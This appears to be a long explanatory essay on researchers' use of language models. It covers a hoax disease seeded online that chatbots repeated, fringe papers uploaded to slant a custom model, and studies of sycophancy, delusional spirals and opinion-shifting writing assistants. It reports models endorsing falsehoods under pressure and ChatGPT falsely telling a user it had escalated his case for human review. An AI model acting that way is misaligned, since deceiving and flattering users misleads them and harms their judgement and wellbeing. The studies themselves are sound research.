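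### An invented disease

The retracted paper on dark circles also treats an invented disease as real and cites a source for it. Its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is the medical abbreviation for dark circles). Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the disease to show her students how information gets into language models, and several chatbots presented it as real.

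In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher said she spread the disease's name across several places that would look credible. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Much of the text that developers use for training comes from Common Crawl, an organization that has been collecting web pages since 2007. But she thought that there were too few mentions for the models to pick up the name and that some filter would catch it.

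The team made the hoax easy to detect. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The methods section of one preprint states that "this entire paper is made up", including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a cartoon villain. The condition's name should also have made a doctor suspicious, because medicine uses the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

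Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Some of the questions that led to these answers named the condition, but others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as allergies and conjunctivitis. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

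The timing suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the disease by searching the web. They were already describing it in April, and the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, went online only on May 6. Developers usually need much longer than a few weeks to train a model on new text and release it. If the chatbots did find the disease online, web search caused the error. Web search protects against invented references, but it also gives a model access to recent posts, whether or not they are reliable.

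Only the hoaxers had written about bixonimania, so every page a search could find was part of the hoax. A false claim about asthma would have appeared among many thousands of sound papers. Search results can also all come from one source without deception, when a term is new, rare or specific to one research group. Researchers deal with such terms more often than most people do.

The paper by Banchhor and colleagues appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024. Osmanovic Thunström takes the growing number of fake references in academic papers as a sign that researchers rely on AI without reading their sources. That may have happened here, but a single sentence with a citation is not enough to show it, because people copied references they had not read long before chatbots existed. Either way, anyone who had read the preprint's methods section would have known not to cite it.

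Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation then made the disease look more credible to the models. By then a search could turn up two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, all of which traced back to a single source. Counting sources is therefore a poor test of an unfamiliar claim. A better test is to follow the citations back to whoever first reported the observation and check what they observed.

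The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew the second preprint on April 10, nearly two years after posting it. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after the press reported the hoax. An ordinary mistake in an obscure paper could last much longer because no author is planning to reveal it. But this was a single test with an invented term, and it doesn't show how often models repeat false claims about subjects with a large literature.

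### Forming a picture of a field

After reading enough papers and summaries, a researcher forms a view of what a field has established, what its members dispute and which work they ignore. The last is especially hard to learn from text. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists learn what not to read by spending years with other experts. Fringe papers often look like normal ones, and specialists dismiss them without writing down why. A language model has only the text, and it usually gives the mainstream answer because mainstream work makes up most of the technical text on the internet.

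Collins, who is not a physicist but has spent 45 years among scientists who study gravitational waves, tested several models on a less well-known question. He asked them to write up the supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two models flagged that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low. Collins and colleagues concede that devising this prompt took expertise. A request to write a paper also does not invite a model to question the premise, and more recent models may well do better. But newcomers to a field are likely to ask questions with false premises, and they will not know which ones those are.

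The choice of sources can also distort a model's answers. Collins and colleagues took ten papers on the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism, from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. They uploaded the papers to a customized version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, with instructions to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. They then asked whether the constant can be expressed using a number from the physics of crystals. The ordinary GPT-5.1 answered that there is no known relationship, and two physicists scored this answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The customized version answered that there is one, and both physicists gave it 0. Selecting the papers took about ten hours, and the model did not need retraining.

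The instructions ruled out any comparison with other work, so the result shows how easily someone could build a misleading tool, not how often ordinary tools mislead. But researchers can create a milder version of such a tool by accident. Someone who uploads ten papers by her supervisor's collaborators and asks for answers based only on them will get a fluent account of one school of thought. She can reduce the risk by including a review by a critic, or by asking someone in the field which papers people there no longer take seriously.

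### How far to trust a model's facts

Researchers who use models every day disagree about whether it is reasonable to learn facts from them without checking each one. Some treat a model's answer as the same kind of evidence as a colleague's word, though somewhat less reliable. They argue that nobody verifies everything a colleague says, and that people once raised similar objections to Wikipedia. In their view, models may get details wrong but reliably reproduce the concepts and distinctions that experts use. A model might misstate a deadline in bankruptcy law, for example, but it will not make up a false account of how bankruptcy works. They think a newcomer mostly needs that structure and can learn the details later.

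Others think the comparison with a colleague fails because a colleague is more likely to admit that she doesn't know something. If you ask her about crop rotation in seventeenth-century Spain, she will probably say she has no idea. A model is more likely to produce an answer, which may be outdated or so vague that it satisfies the reader without informing her. Every subject has questions that models get wrong, often close to ones they get right, and a non-expert cannot tell them apart, so it isn't enough to be careful only in the subjects where models do badly. One researcher who relied heavily on a model for a project in early 2025 later read more about parts of the subject without it, and concluded that the model had given him a very misleading big picture.

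That experience directly contradicts the claim that models get the broad structure right, but it comes from one project with a model that is almost two years old. Those who trust models more also report that models make things up far less than they did at the start of 2025. Both sides argue largely from personal experience, which is weak evidence here because people who do not check a model's answers will rarely find out when those answers are wrong.

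The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because several of the critics accept using a model to find what people have written, or to learn enough about a subject to read better sources. They object mainly to presenting the resulting view to others as knowledge. The case for trust is also strongest where users quickly discover mistakes. A person setting up a camera can follow a model's instructions even if half the menus it describes do not exist, because she can see the real menu and send the model a photograph of it. A researcher who asks a model why a social movement failed in the 1970s gets no such correction.

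### When one wrong claim matters

An account can be likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is very likely to be true. If an account makes n claims, each true with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is pⁿ. For 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the account will contain one error on average.

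| Number of claims | All true if each is 95% reliable | All true if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

To have a 95% chance that all 20 are true, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

In practice, errors in a model's account of a field are often not independent. In the extreme case, a model gets everything about a field right 95% of the time and everything wrong the other 5%. Each claim is still 95% reliable, but the chance that all 20 are true is now also 95%. When the model does fail, the result is much worse than one isolated error, because the false claims support one another and the reader sees no contradiction. People who trust models for the broad structure of a field are in effect assuming that errors are scattered and that this kind of failure is rare.

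Scattered errors do the most damage when a conclusion needs every claim to be true. A historical explanation in which each event led to the next fails if one of the events did not happen, and a mathematical argument fails if it uses a theorem that does not hold under the argument's assumptions. The claim that nobody has studied a question is especially fragile, since a single missed paper refutes it. In such cases the researcher should check every step herself, or shorten the argument until she can.

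A false claim does less harm when it is one of many that support a conclusion. If a model summarizes 20 studies on whether class size affects test scores and reverses the result of one small study, the overall impression will hardly change. A rough picture is also enough when the next step will quickly expose a serious mistake. An economist who wants to know whether auction theory could help with her problem can ask a model for an overview and spend an afternoon with a textbook if the answer looks promising. She loses only that afternoon if the overview wrongly made auction theory look relevant, but she may never discover the mistake if it wrongly made the theory look irrelevant.

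## Testing an idea in conversation with a model

A researcher who has read about a question usually has a guess about the answer. A language model is a convenient place to test that guess, because it replies at once and can draw on a wider literature than most colleagues know. But once she has told the model her guess, the guess can affect which evidence the model gives her.

### How true examples mislead a rational user

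*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how someone who reasons perfectly can become almost certain of a false hypothesis without the model stating anything false. The user forms a hypothesis from what she has seen so far and states it, and the model replies with examples that fit it. She counts these as independent evidence, as if the model had picked them without knowing what she believed, and becomes more confident. This can happen without any deliberate attempt to persuade her.

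Suppose she wants to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The true rule allows 100 triples, but she suspects a narrower rule that allows only 10 of them. She starts by thinking the two rules equally likely. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by how much more probable the evidence is under one rule than under the other. If examples are drawn at random from the triples allowed by whichever rule is true, each of her 10 triples has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the wide one. One fitting triple therefore moves her from even odds to 10 to 1 for the wrong rule. Three fitting triples, drawn independently, move her to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1.

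Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the model picked its examples at random from all 100 triples. If it had, the first triple would have refuted her rule with probability 0.9, and the chance of three fitting triples in a row would have been 1 in 1,000. A model that always picks from her 10 triples would produce a fitting one whichever rule were true, so her three examples were equally probable under either rule and her odds should have stayed even.

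In Batista and Griffiths's general result, a user's support for a hypothesis h after n examples is log p(h) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h), where p(h) is her initial belief in h and the dᵢ are the examples. As n grows, the hypothesis that best predicts the examples comes to have the most support. This is the true hypothesis, or the closest one available, when the examples come from the world, but it is the user's own hypothesis when the examples are generated from it.

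They also prove that such conversations leave the average belief of a large group of users unchanged. In the example, half the users propose the narrow rule, and after seeing one triple that fits it, they each give it a probability of 10/11. The other half propose the wide rule, so the model picks from all 100 triples. Nine in ten of these users see a triple that refutes the narrow rule, and one in ten sees a triple that fits it and raises its probability to 10/11. The group's average belief in the narrow rule is then 0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.5, the same as before, even though nearly everyone has become more certain.

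A political scientist might make the same mistake with historical cases. She suspects that droughts cause coups and asks a model whether this is plausible. It lists five real coups that followed droughts. Since droughts and coups are both fairly common, the model could have found five such cases even if the two were unrelated. To test her idea, she would also need to look at droughts that no coup followed.

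Knowing that a model may be sycophantic reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot that, on some share of its turns, gave whatever reply best supported the user's latest opinion. Users hardly ever reached 99% confidence in a falsehood when the chatbot was never sycophantic, but half did when it was sycophantic on every turn and could invent evidence. Limiting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, as did making users aware of possible sycophancy and letting them estimate how common it was. Even with both protections, users went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Wary users did worse with a chatbot that selected which truths to share than with one that made things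 up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulated users had no other source of information, so these rates don't predict how often real users would be misled, but the result is a good reason not to rely on vigilance alone.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then presented another sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was only that all three numbers are even, but people tend to begin with a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

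The researchers varied how the assistant chose its sequences:

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the assistant to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

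The default model had about the same effect as a model instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, though 70% of them still failed. Their confidence fell sharply, as it should have, because most of them had a wrong guess and saw evidence against it. The case for deliberately contradictory sequences is weaker. They clearly lowered confidence, but the difference in how often the contradicted and confirmed groups found the rule was small enough to be due to chance.

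Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences. People may have left because they were stuck, which would make random examples look better than they are. But even if 16% of the random group also left without making a final guess, and all of them would have guessed wrong, that group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times the default group's.

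The artificial task is a bigger limitation. Participants earned $1.10, took about five minutes and had no prior interest in the answer. They received sequences from the assistant, whereas a researcher can collect her own data. The random condition also has no real equivalent in research, since nobody can draw random examples from a truth they don't know. The fivefold difference is therefore a poor guide to how much a researcher would lose.

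### Confirmation without a user to please

Batista and Griffiths point out that a model might take a stated rule as a request to verify it, and so look for examples that support it. GPT-5.1 may therefore not have been flattering anyone in this experiment. Models also have their own confirmation bias. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models similar puzzles with no user involved. Each model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, for up to 45 rounds.

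All 11 models proposed more triples that fit their current guess at the rule than triples that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most rules, 73%, and proposed about two triples that didn't fit its guess for every three that did. Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, proposed only one for every seven and found 41%. Models that tried to refute their guesses more often tended to find more rules.

Preferring tests that fit the guess can be reasonable, because when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess may break the rule and show that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, where this seldom happens, and the newest model they tested is well behind current ones. Still, a researcher who has a model run analyses on its own should not assume that it will include tests that could disprove the hypothesis.

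### How often current models give way

How often a model gives way to its user depends mainly on whether it can check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight recent models with their reasoning mode switched off, then pushed a wrong or contestable answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted that answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts, 6.4% of those about logic puzzles where a single clue refuted it, and 29.7% of those about puzzles where refuting it took at least four clues. For personal choices, which have no correct answer, the figure was 77.0%. On contested policy questions the average was 13.1%, but Grok 4.3 took the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%.

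On the hard puzzles, much of this was deference. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% about puzzles they could not. Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer to any of them. But GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed what the user wanted about 90% of the time on personal choices.

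None of the questions asked whether a research idea was promising, so the 77% figure does not apply to questions of that kind. But feedback on such questions is weak, and a model cannot settle them by reasoning for longer, as it can with a puzzle. Its reply probably depends more on what its training rewarded.

Models are more likely to give in the longer a user argues. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never gave in and made a new argument on every turn. Each conversation began with a question that rests on a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Within five turns, the four commercial models had endorsed the falsehood in 25% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of conversations. Within 25 turns, they had done so in 65% to 97%. In a few of these conversations, the model had the fact wrong from the start.

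Where Tang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, it usually still contained the correct answer when the model gave way. This looks more like sycophancy than like a model deferring because it doesn't know the answer. The two studies also differ on how easily models abandon facts, and their methods explain at least part of this. Yang and colleagues used a fixed script and counted only the last reply, while Tang and colleagues adapted each argument to the previous reply and counted the first surrender. When Tang and colleagues used fixed scripts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, its five-turn surrender rate fell from 50% to 20%. Few researchers would defend a false claim 24 times in a row, but someone who develops a favourite theory with a chatbot over several weeks may do something similar without noticing.

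Newer models are better at resisting one obvious way of asking for agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models for yes-or-no advice on 20 decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Many recent models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question. But when the user first said they had settled on Luna and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Recent models seem to have become less affected by the leading phrase, more than by the user's preference itself.

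### Discoveries that were not discoveries

In the most serious reported cases, a chatbot helped convince someone that they had made a major discovery. The best documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks spent three weeks in the spring of 2025 believing he had found a revolutionary mathematical theory, and that he is now suing OpenAI. He wrote 90,000 words to ChatGPT and received more than a million back, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man spends 300 hours with ChatGPT, ends up with mental health issues* (Pakistan Today, 2025) reports that ChatGPT also falsely told him it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy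 but continued anyway.

In April 2025, Tom Millar, a Canadian former prison officer, asked ChatGPT about the speed of light. He recalls it replying, "Nobody's ever thought of things this way." The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) recounts that within weeks he had submitted dozens of papers on black holes, neutrinos and the Big Bang to scientific journals. He also wrote a book of nearly 400 pages on a unified theory of the universe. He began to doubt it all months later, after his wife had left him and he had read about another Canadian with a similar story.

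In a third case, a student in his twenties started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he had a method for predicting the stock market and that it would protect Europe from American tariffs. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports that ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs and that the man had no history of mental illness. He recovered and had a full-time job seven months after leaving hospital.

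It is hard to tell from such cases how much the chatbot contributed. Mania can itself cause grandiose ideas and frantic activity, so the student's illness may have driven some of his use of ChatGPT, even if that use also contributed to his illness. Chandra and colleagues cite a project that had documented almost 300 cases, which is few given the vast number of users. For most researchers, the likelier harm is much milder, such as spending half a year on a weak idea because a model kept producing arguments in its favor, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

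Some discoveries that people make with chatbots are real. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues made a significant discovery using a version of ChatGPT. Earlier versions had not impressed Strominger because their answers sounded clever but did not hold up under scrutiny. He could tell because he knew the physics. Brooks and Millar had much less to go on besides the replies of the chatbot that had helped them produce the idea. As real discoveries with chatbots become more common, people will find an enthusiastic reply easier to believe, even when it is wrong.

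### Comparing the remedies

Hiding one's own view is the technique with the strongest evidence. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable questions as sets of statements with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in reply to the questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in reply to the statements. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering also reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced it only a little. Some of the gap is unsurprising because a bare question contains no opinion to agree with, which is also why hiding one's view works. The study measured the models' replies, so it remains unknown whether people who hide their views end up with more accurate ones.

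Leaving an opinion out is better than sounding unsure about it, because studies disagree about which tone makes models least likely to defer to the user. Dubois and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. Parikh found nearly the opposite, with "maybe?" drawing more agreement than "right?" in almost every model. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, a bare wrong statement swayed the models most and a stated conviction usually swayed them least.

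So the political scientist should ask what researchers know about droughts and coups, without mentioning her theory. If she wants to compare two explanations, she can follow Parikh's design and ask in one conversation whether the first is better and in another whether the second is. If both answers are yes, she can't rely on either. Her view is harder to hide when she wants comments on a draft that argues for it. In that case, she can ask for the best rival explanation and for an observation that would decide between it and hers.

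The evidence for asking a model for disconfirming cases is more mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two such prompts. One told the model to reverse some property of its last triple, and the other told it to look for the rule and its opposite at the same time. Among the six models that reason before answering, the prompts raised the average rate of finding the rule from 42% to 56%, but the other models improved little or not at all. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people who saw contradicting sequences found the rule about half as often as those who saw random ones. A model can raise objections to a true hypothesis as well as a false one, so getting objections is no more informative than getting agreement, and the researcher has to check whether each objection is correct.

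She can often do better by choosing cases before anyone knows whether they fit her idea. For example, she could ask for every severe drought in West Africa between 1960 and 2000, without mentioning coups, and then look up what happened after each one. This is closer to the random sequences that worked best in the experiment, although the list may be incomplete. For parts of an idea that have a definite answer, such as a derivation or a calculation, she should also set the model to reason for as long as it can.

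The evidence that a fresh session helps is only indirect. Tang and colleagues found that models give in more as a conversation goes on. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, says in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have drifted into absurdity. Brooks recovered with help from Google's Gemini, but he had changed both the conversation and the model, so either change might have made the difference. But Yang and colleagues found that 84% of the concessions still in place at the end had first appeared after a single push, so a new session that opens with the same loaded question will probably go the same way. It makes sense to take a few minutes to start again with a short, neutral description of the idea and with the assistant's memory of earlier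 conversations switched off.

No experiment has compared asking a person with any of these remedies. The argument for asking a specialist is that they can notice what the conversation left out. Scientific American describes a proof from OpenAI that settled an old question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. The result at first stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge. He then read the proof as closely as he would a human's work, and he and his colleagues found that it combined existing ideas and was less novel than it had seemed. The proof is still valid, but a newcomer could not have judged how original it was.

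People can be sycophantic too. Chandra and colleagues compare their simulated users to powerful people whose subordinates always agree with them, and a professor who tries out a theory on her own doctoral students has a similar problem. Specialists also rarely listen to strangers with grand claims, and Millar became more isolated when nobody wanted to hear his. A colleague who has no reason to please a researcher will be more useful to her if she asks early, while the idea is still small enough to explain in a few sentences of her own.

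## Writing and publishing

A model can turn a researcher's notes into finished prose in under a minute. If she has only half worked out her idea, the finished prose may keep both her and her readers from noticing. She may also publish claims she does not believe, or come to believe them because a model wrote them for her.

### Drafting as a test of an idea

Researchers writing a paragraph have to explain how one point leads to the next, which they can leave out of their notes. Suppose an economist has noted that the minimum wage rose, that employment did not fall, and that local employers must have had the power to keep wages low. She now needs a sentence connecting the second point to the third. She may find that she cannot write it, because a booming local economy would also explain why employment held up. A model working from the same notes will probably connect the points with "this suggests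 that" and continue without addressing the other explanation.

Researchers who refuse to let models draft for them rely heavily on this argument. In their experience, many of the ideas in a finished piece come up during the writing, and a transition that doesn't work often means that two points don't belong together. But the economist might also discover the gap in her argument while presenting at a seminar, or a model might point it out if she asked for objections. The danger is that a polished draft may make her feel finished, so she doesn't ask for any.

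*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) gives some evidence of how AI changes the work of writing. It draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of ideas and opinions in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central activity and replaced some of the work of forming ideas and putting them into words. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the final text.

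### A paragraph about chip smuggling

Accepting a sentence takes less knowledge than writing it. Someone who knows a lot about the smuggling of AI chips into China asked Claude Fable 5 to introduce the problem in a short paragraph. The result was fluent and would satisfy most readers, but the specialist objected to most of its sentences. Four of the faults were these:

- The paragraph gave the chips' small size as a reason why they are easy to smuggle. Smugglers usually move whole servers, which are bulky, and they seldom hide them. They relabel them as other goods and ship them openly.
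- It put the scale at anywhere from tens of thousands to more than 100,000 chips a year. Such estimates exist, but the specialist considers the low ones almost certainly wrong. The paragraph also named no year, although the volume has varied widely since the export controls began in 2022.
- It described the enforcement agency's budget as "better suited to a far smaller problem". The budget is known, so a figure would have been more useful.
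- It claimed that even the lowest estimate was enough computing power "to matter". In some sense a single chip matters, so this tells the reader nothing.

A fact-checker might pass all four, but the first two would mislead a reader. A person writing the paragraph would have had to choose an estimate, and would have noticed if she did not know which one to use.

This example is a single paragraph, and the specialist used it to argue against such drafts. The prompt contained no notes, and a journalist new to the subject might have made the same mistakes. But a researcher who plans to edit a model's draft has to find faults like these, and the specialist doubts that anyone without the same background would have spotted most of them.

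### Edits that change the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these problems also arise when a person writes the draft and a model revises it. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three small commercial models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They converted every version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared how far each revision had moved from the draft.

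The models' revisions shifted the essays further than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction rather than in many, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits or fix the grammar. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and changed the conclusion to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

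Numerical measures of meaning also pick up style, so some of the measured shift may reflect wording more than argument. Larger models may also follow a grammar-only instruction more faithfully. But even when told to make minimal edits, the models changed the style a great deal, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students changed the share of each kind of word by less than 5%. In a research paper, removing "we" can obscure who made a choice.

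Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 to a control group that wrote without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was.

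The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been both more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let the model write it. The trial therefore gives only weak evidence that heavy use makes essays more neutral. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

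### How co-writing can shift the writer's opinion

A writer can also end up agreeing with what the model suggests. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good when it helped one group of these writers, and that it is bad when it helped the other.

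Judges who rated the posts sentence by sentence found that each group had moved towards its assistant's side. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the average shift was 0.29, or half a standard deviation. People in a hurry shifted more, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

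Participants might have accepted the assistant's wording just for convenience, so Jakesch and colleagues then asked them for their own views. Of those who used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Both assistants shifted these answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half of their effect on the writing. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant's suggestions opposed, more than half found the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

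*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) first reported a later pair of experiments that helps to explain why. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some got suggestions in favor of testing as they typed, and others read a list of the same arguments before they began. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did, which suggests that learning new arguments does not alone explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. Since Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, this group probably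 began further from the assistant's position than average.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. The experiments could not separate several possible causes. People may infer what they think from what they have written, adjust their views to match it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall.

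All of these assistants were instructed to take one side, so the results show what a slanted model can do, and an ordinary one may do less. The essays were short, and the researchers measured opinions soon afterwards. An experienced historian would probably shift less on her own subject than someone asked about fracking in an online survey. She is easier to influence in the parts of a paper where she has no settled view, such as its policy implications. A researcher seldom knows which way her assistant leans, though the influence can be welcome. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked?* describes a study of 672 people that tested whether writing suggestions could reduce gender bias in hiring evaluations.

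### Text as testimony

When a scientist writes that a result is robust, readers learn that she believes it, that she has reasons they can ask about, and that her reputation will suffer if she is wrong. TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that text from a model gives readers none of this. The person who posted it did not form each claim, and the model will not remember the claims, defend them or learn from being wrong. Publishing such text as one's own therefore misleads readers even if every sentence is true.

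A practical problem with model-written text is that readers can no longer trace a claim to its origin. Suppose two colleagues warn a researcher that a dataset is unreliable. If she asks where they learned this, she may find that both heard it from the same person, so she has only one independent warning. If a model wrote both warnings, the colleagues may not know where the claim came from.

Commenters objected that models may well have something like beliefs, but one of them pointed out that the argument does not depend on this. Even if a model has beliefs, a sentence it writes is not the author's testimony, and neither is a sentence written by a human ghostwriter. Ghostwriters cost too much for most people to use for everyday writing.

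A stronger objection is that readers often care more about whether a text is true than about who believes it. A comment on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compares two extreme cases. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Anyone could check it by computer, so it would be just as valuable if a model had found it. The other is a collection of veterans' accounts of abuses in the Vietnam War, which would be worthless if a model had made them up.

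Research papers contain both kinds of text. Readers can assess a proof or a public dataset without relying on its author, but how much they should trust a description of fieldwork, or a judgement that a body of evidence is weak, depends on who wrote it. The argument is strongest where feedback is weak, because readers who cannot check a claim have to rely on its author.

### Authors who dictate, edit and vouch

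TsviBT concedes that the objection gets weaker the more a person changes the model's text. The AI researcher Neel Nanda offers his own practice as a case where it should no longer apply. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), he says he often dictates a rough draft, then gives Google's Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing. He edits the result until he is happy with it, cuts anything that would be false testimony, and stands by the content "as much as if I'd written it myself". If so, readers lose little, because he holds the beliefs and can answer questions about them.

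People may vouch for such text too easily. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, replied that users are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind it. Established users got it wrong less often than new ones, but still too often.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

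About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also trusted the AI-assisted writers more. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In another experiment, with 669 writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably lead people to edit more or to prefer their own version.

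The findings on extremity seem to conflict with the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial. One possible explanation is that a model tends to balance the two sides when it has no position to defend, but argues more firmly than its user would when it has one. In both cases, the author publishes a view that differs from her own.

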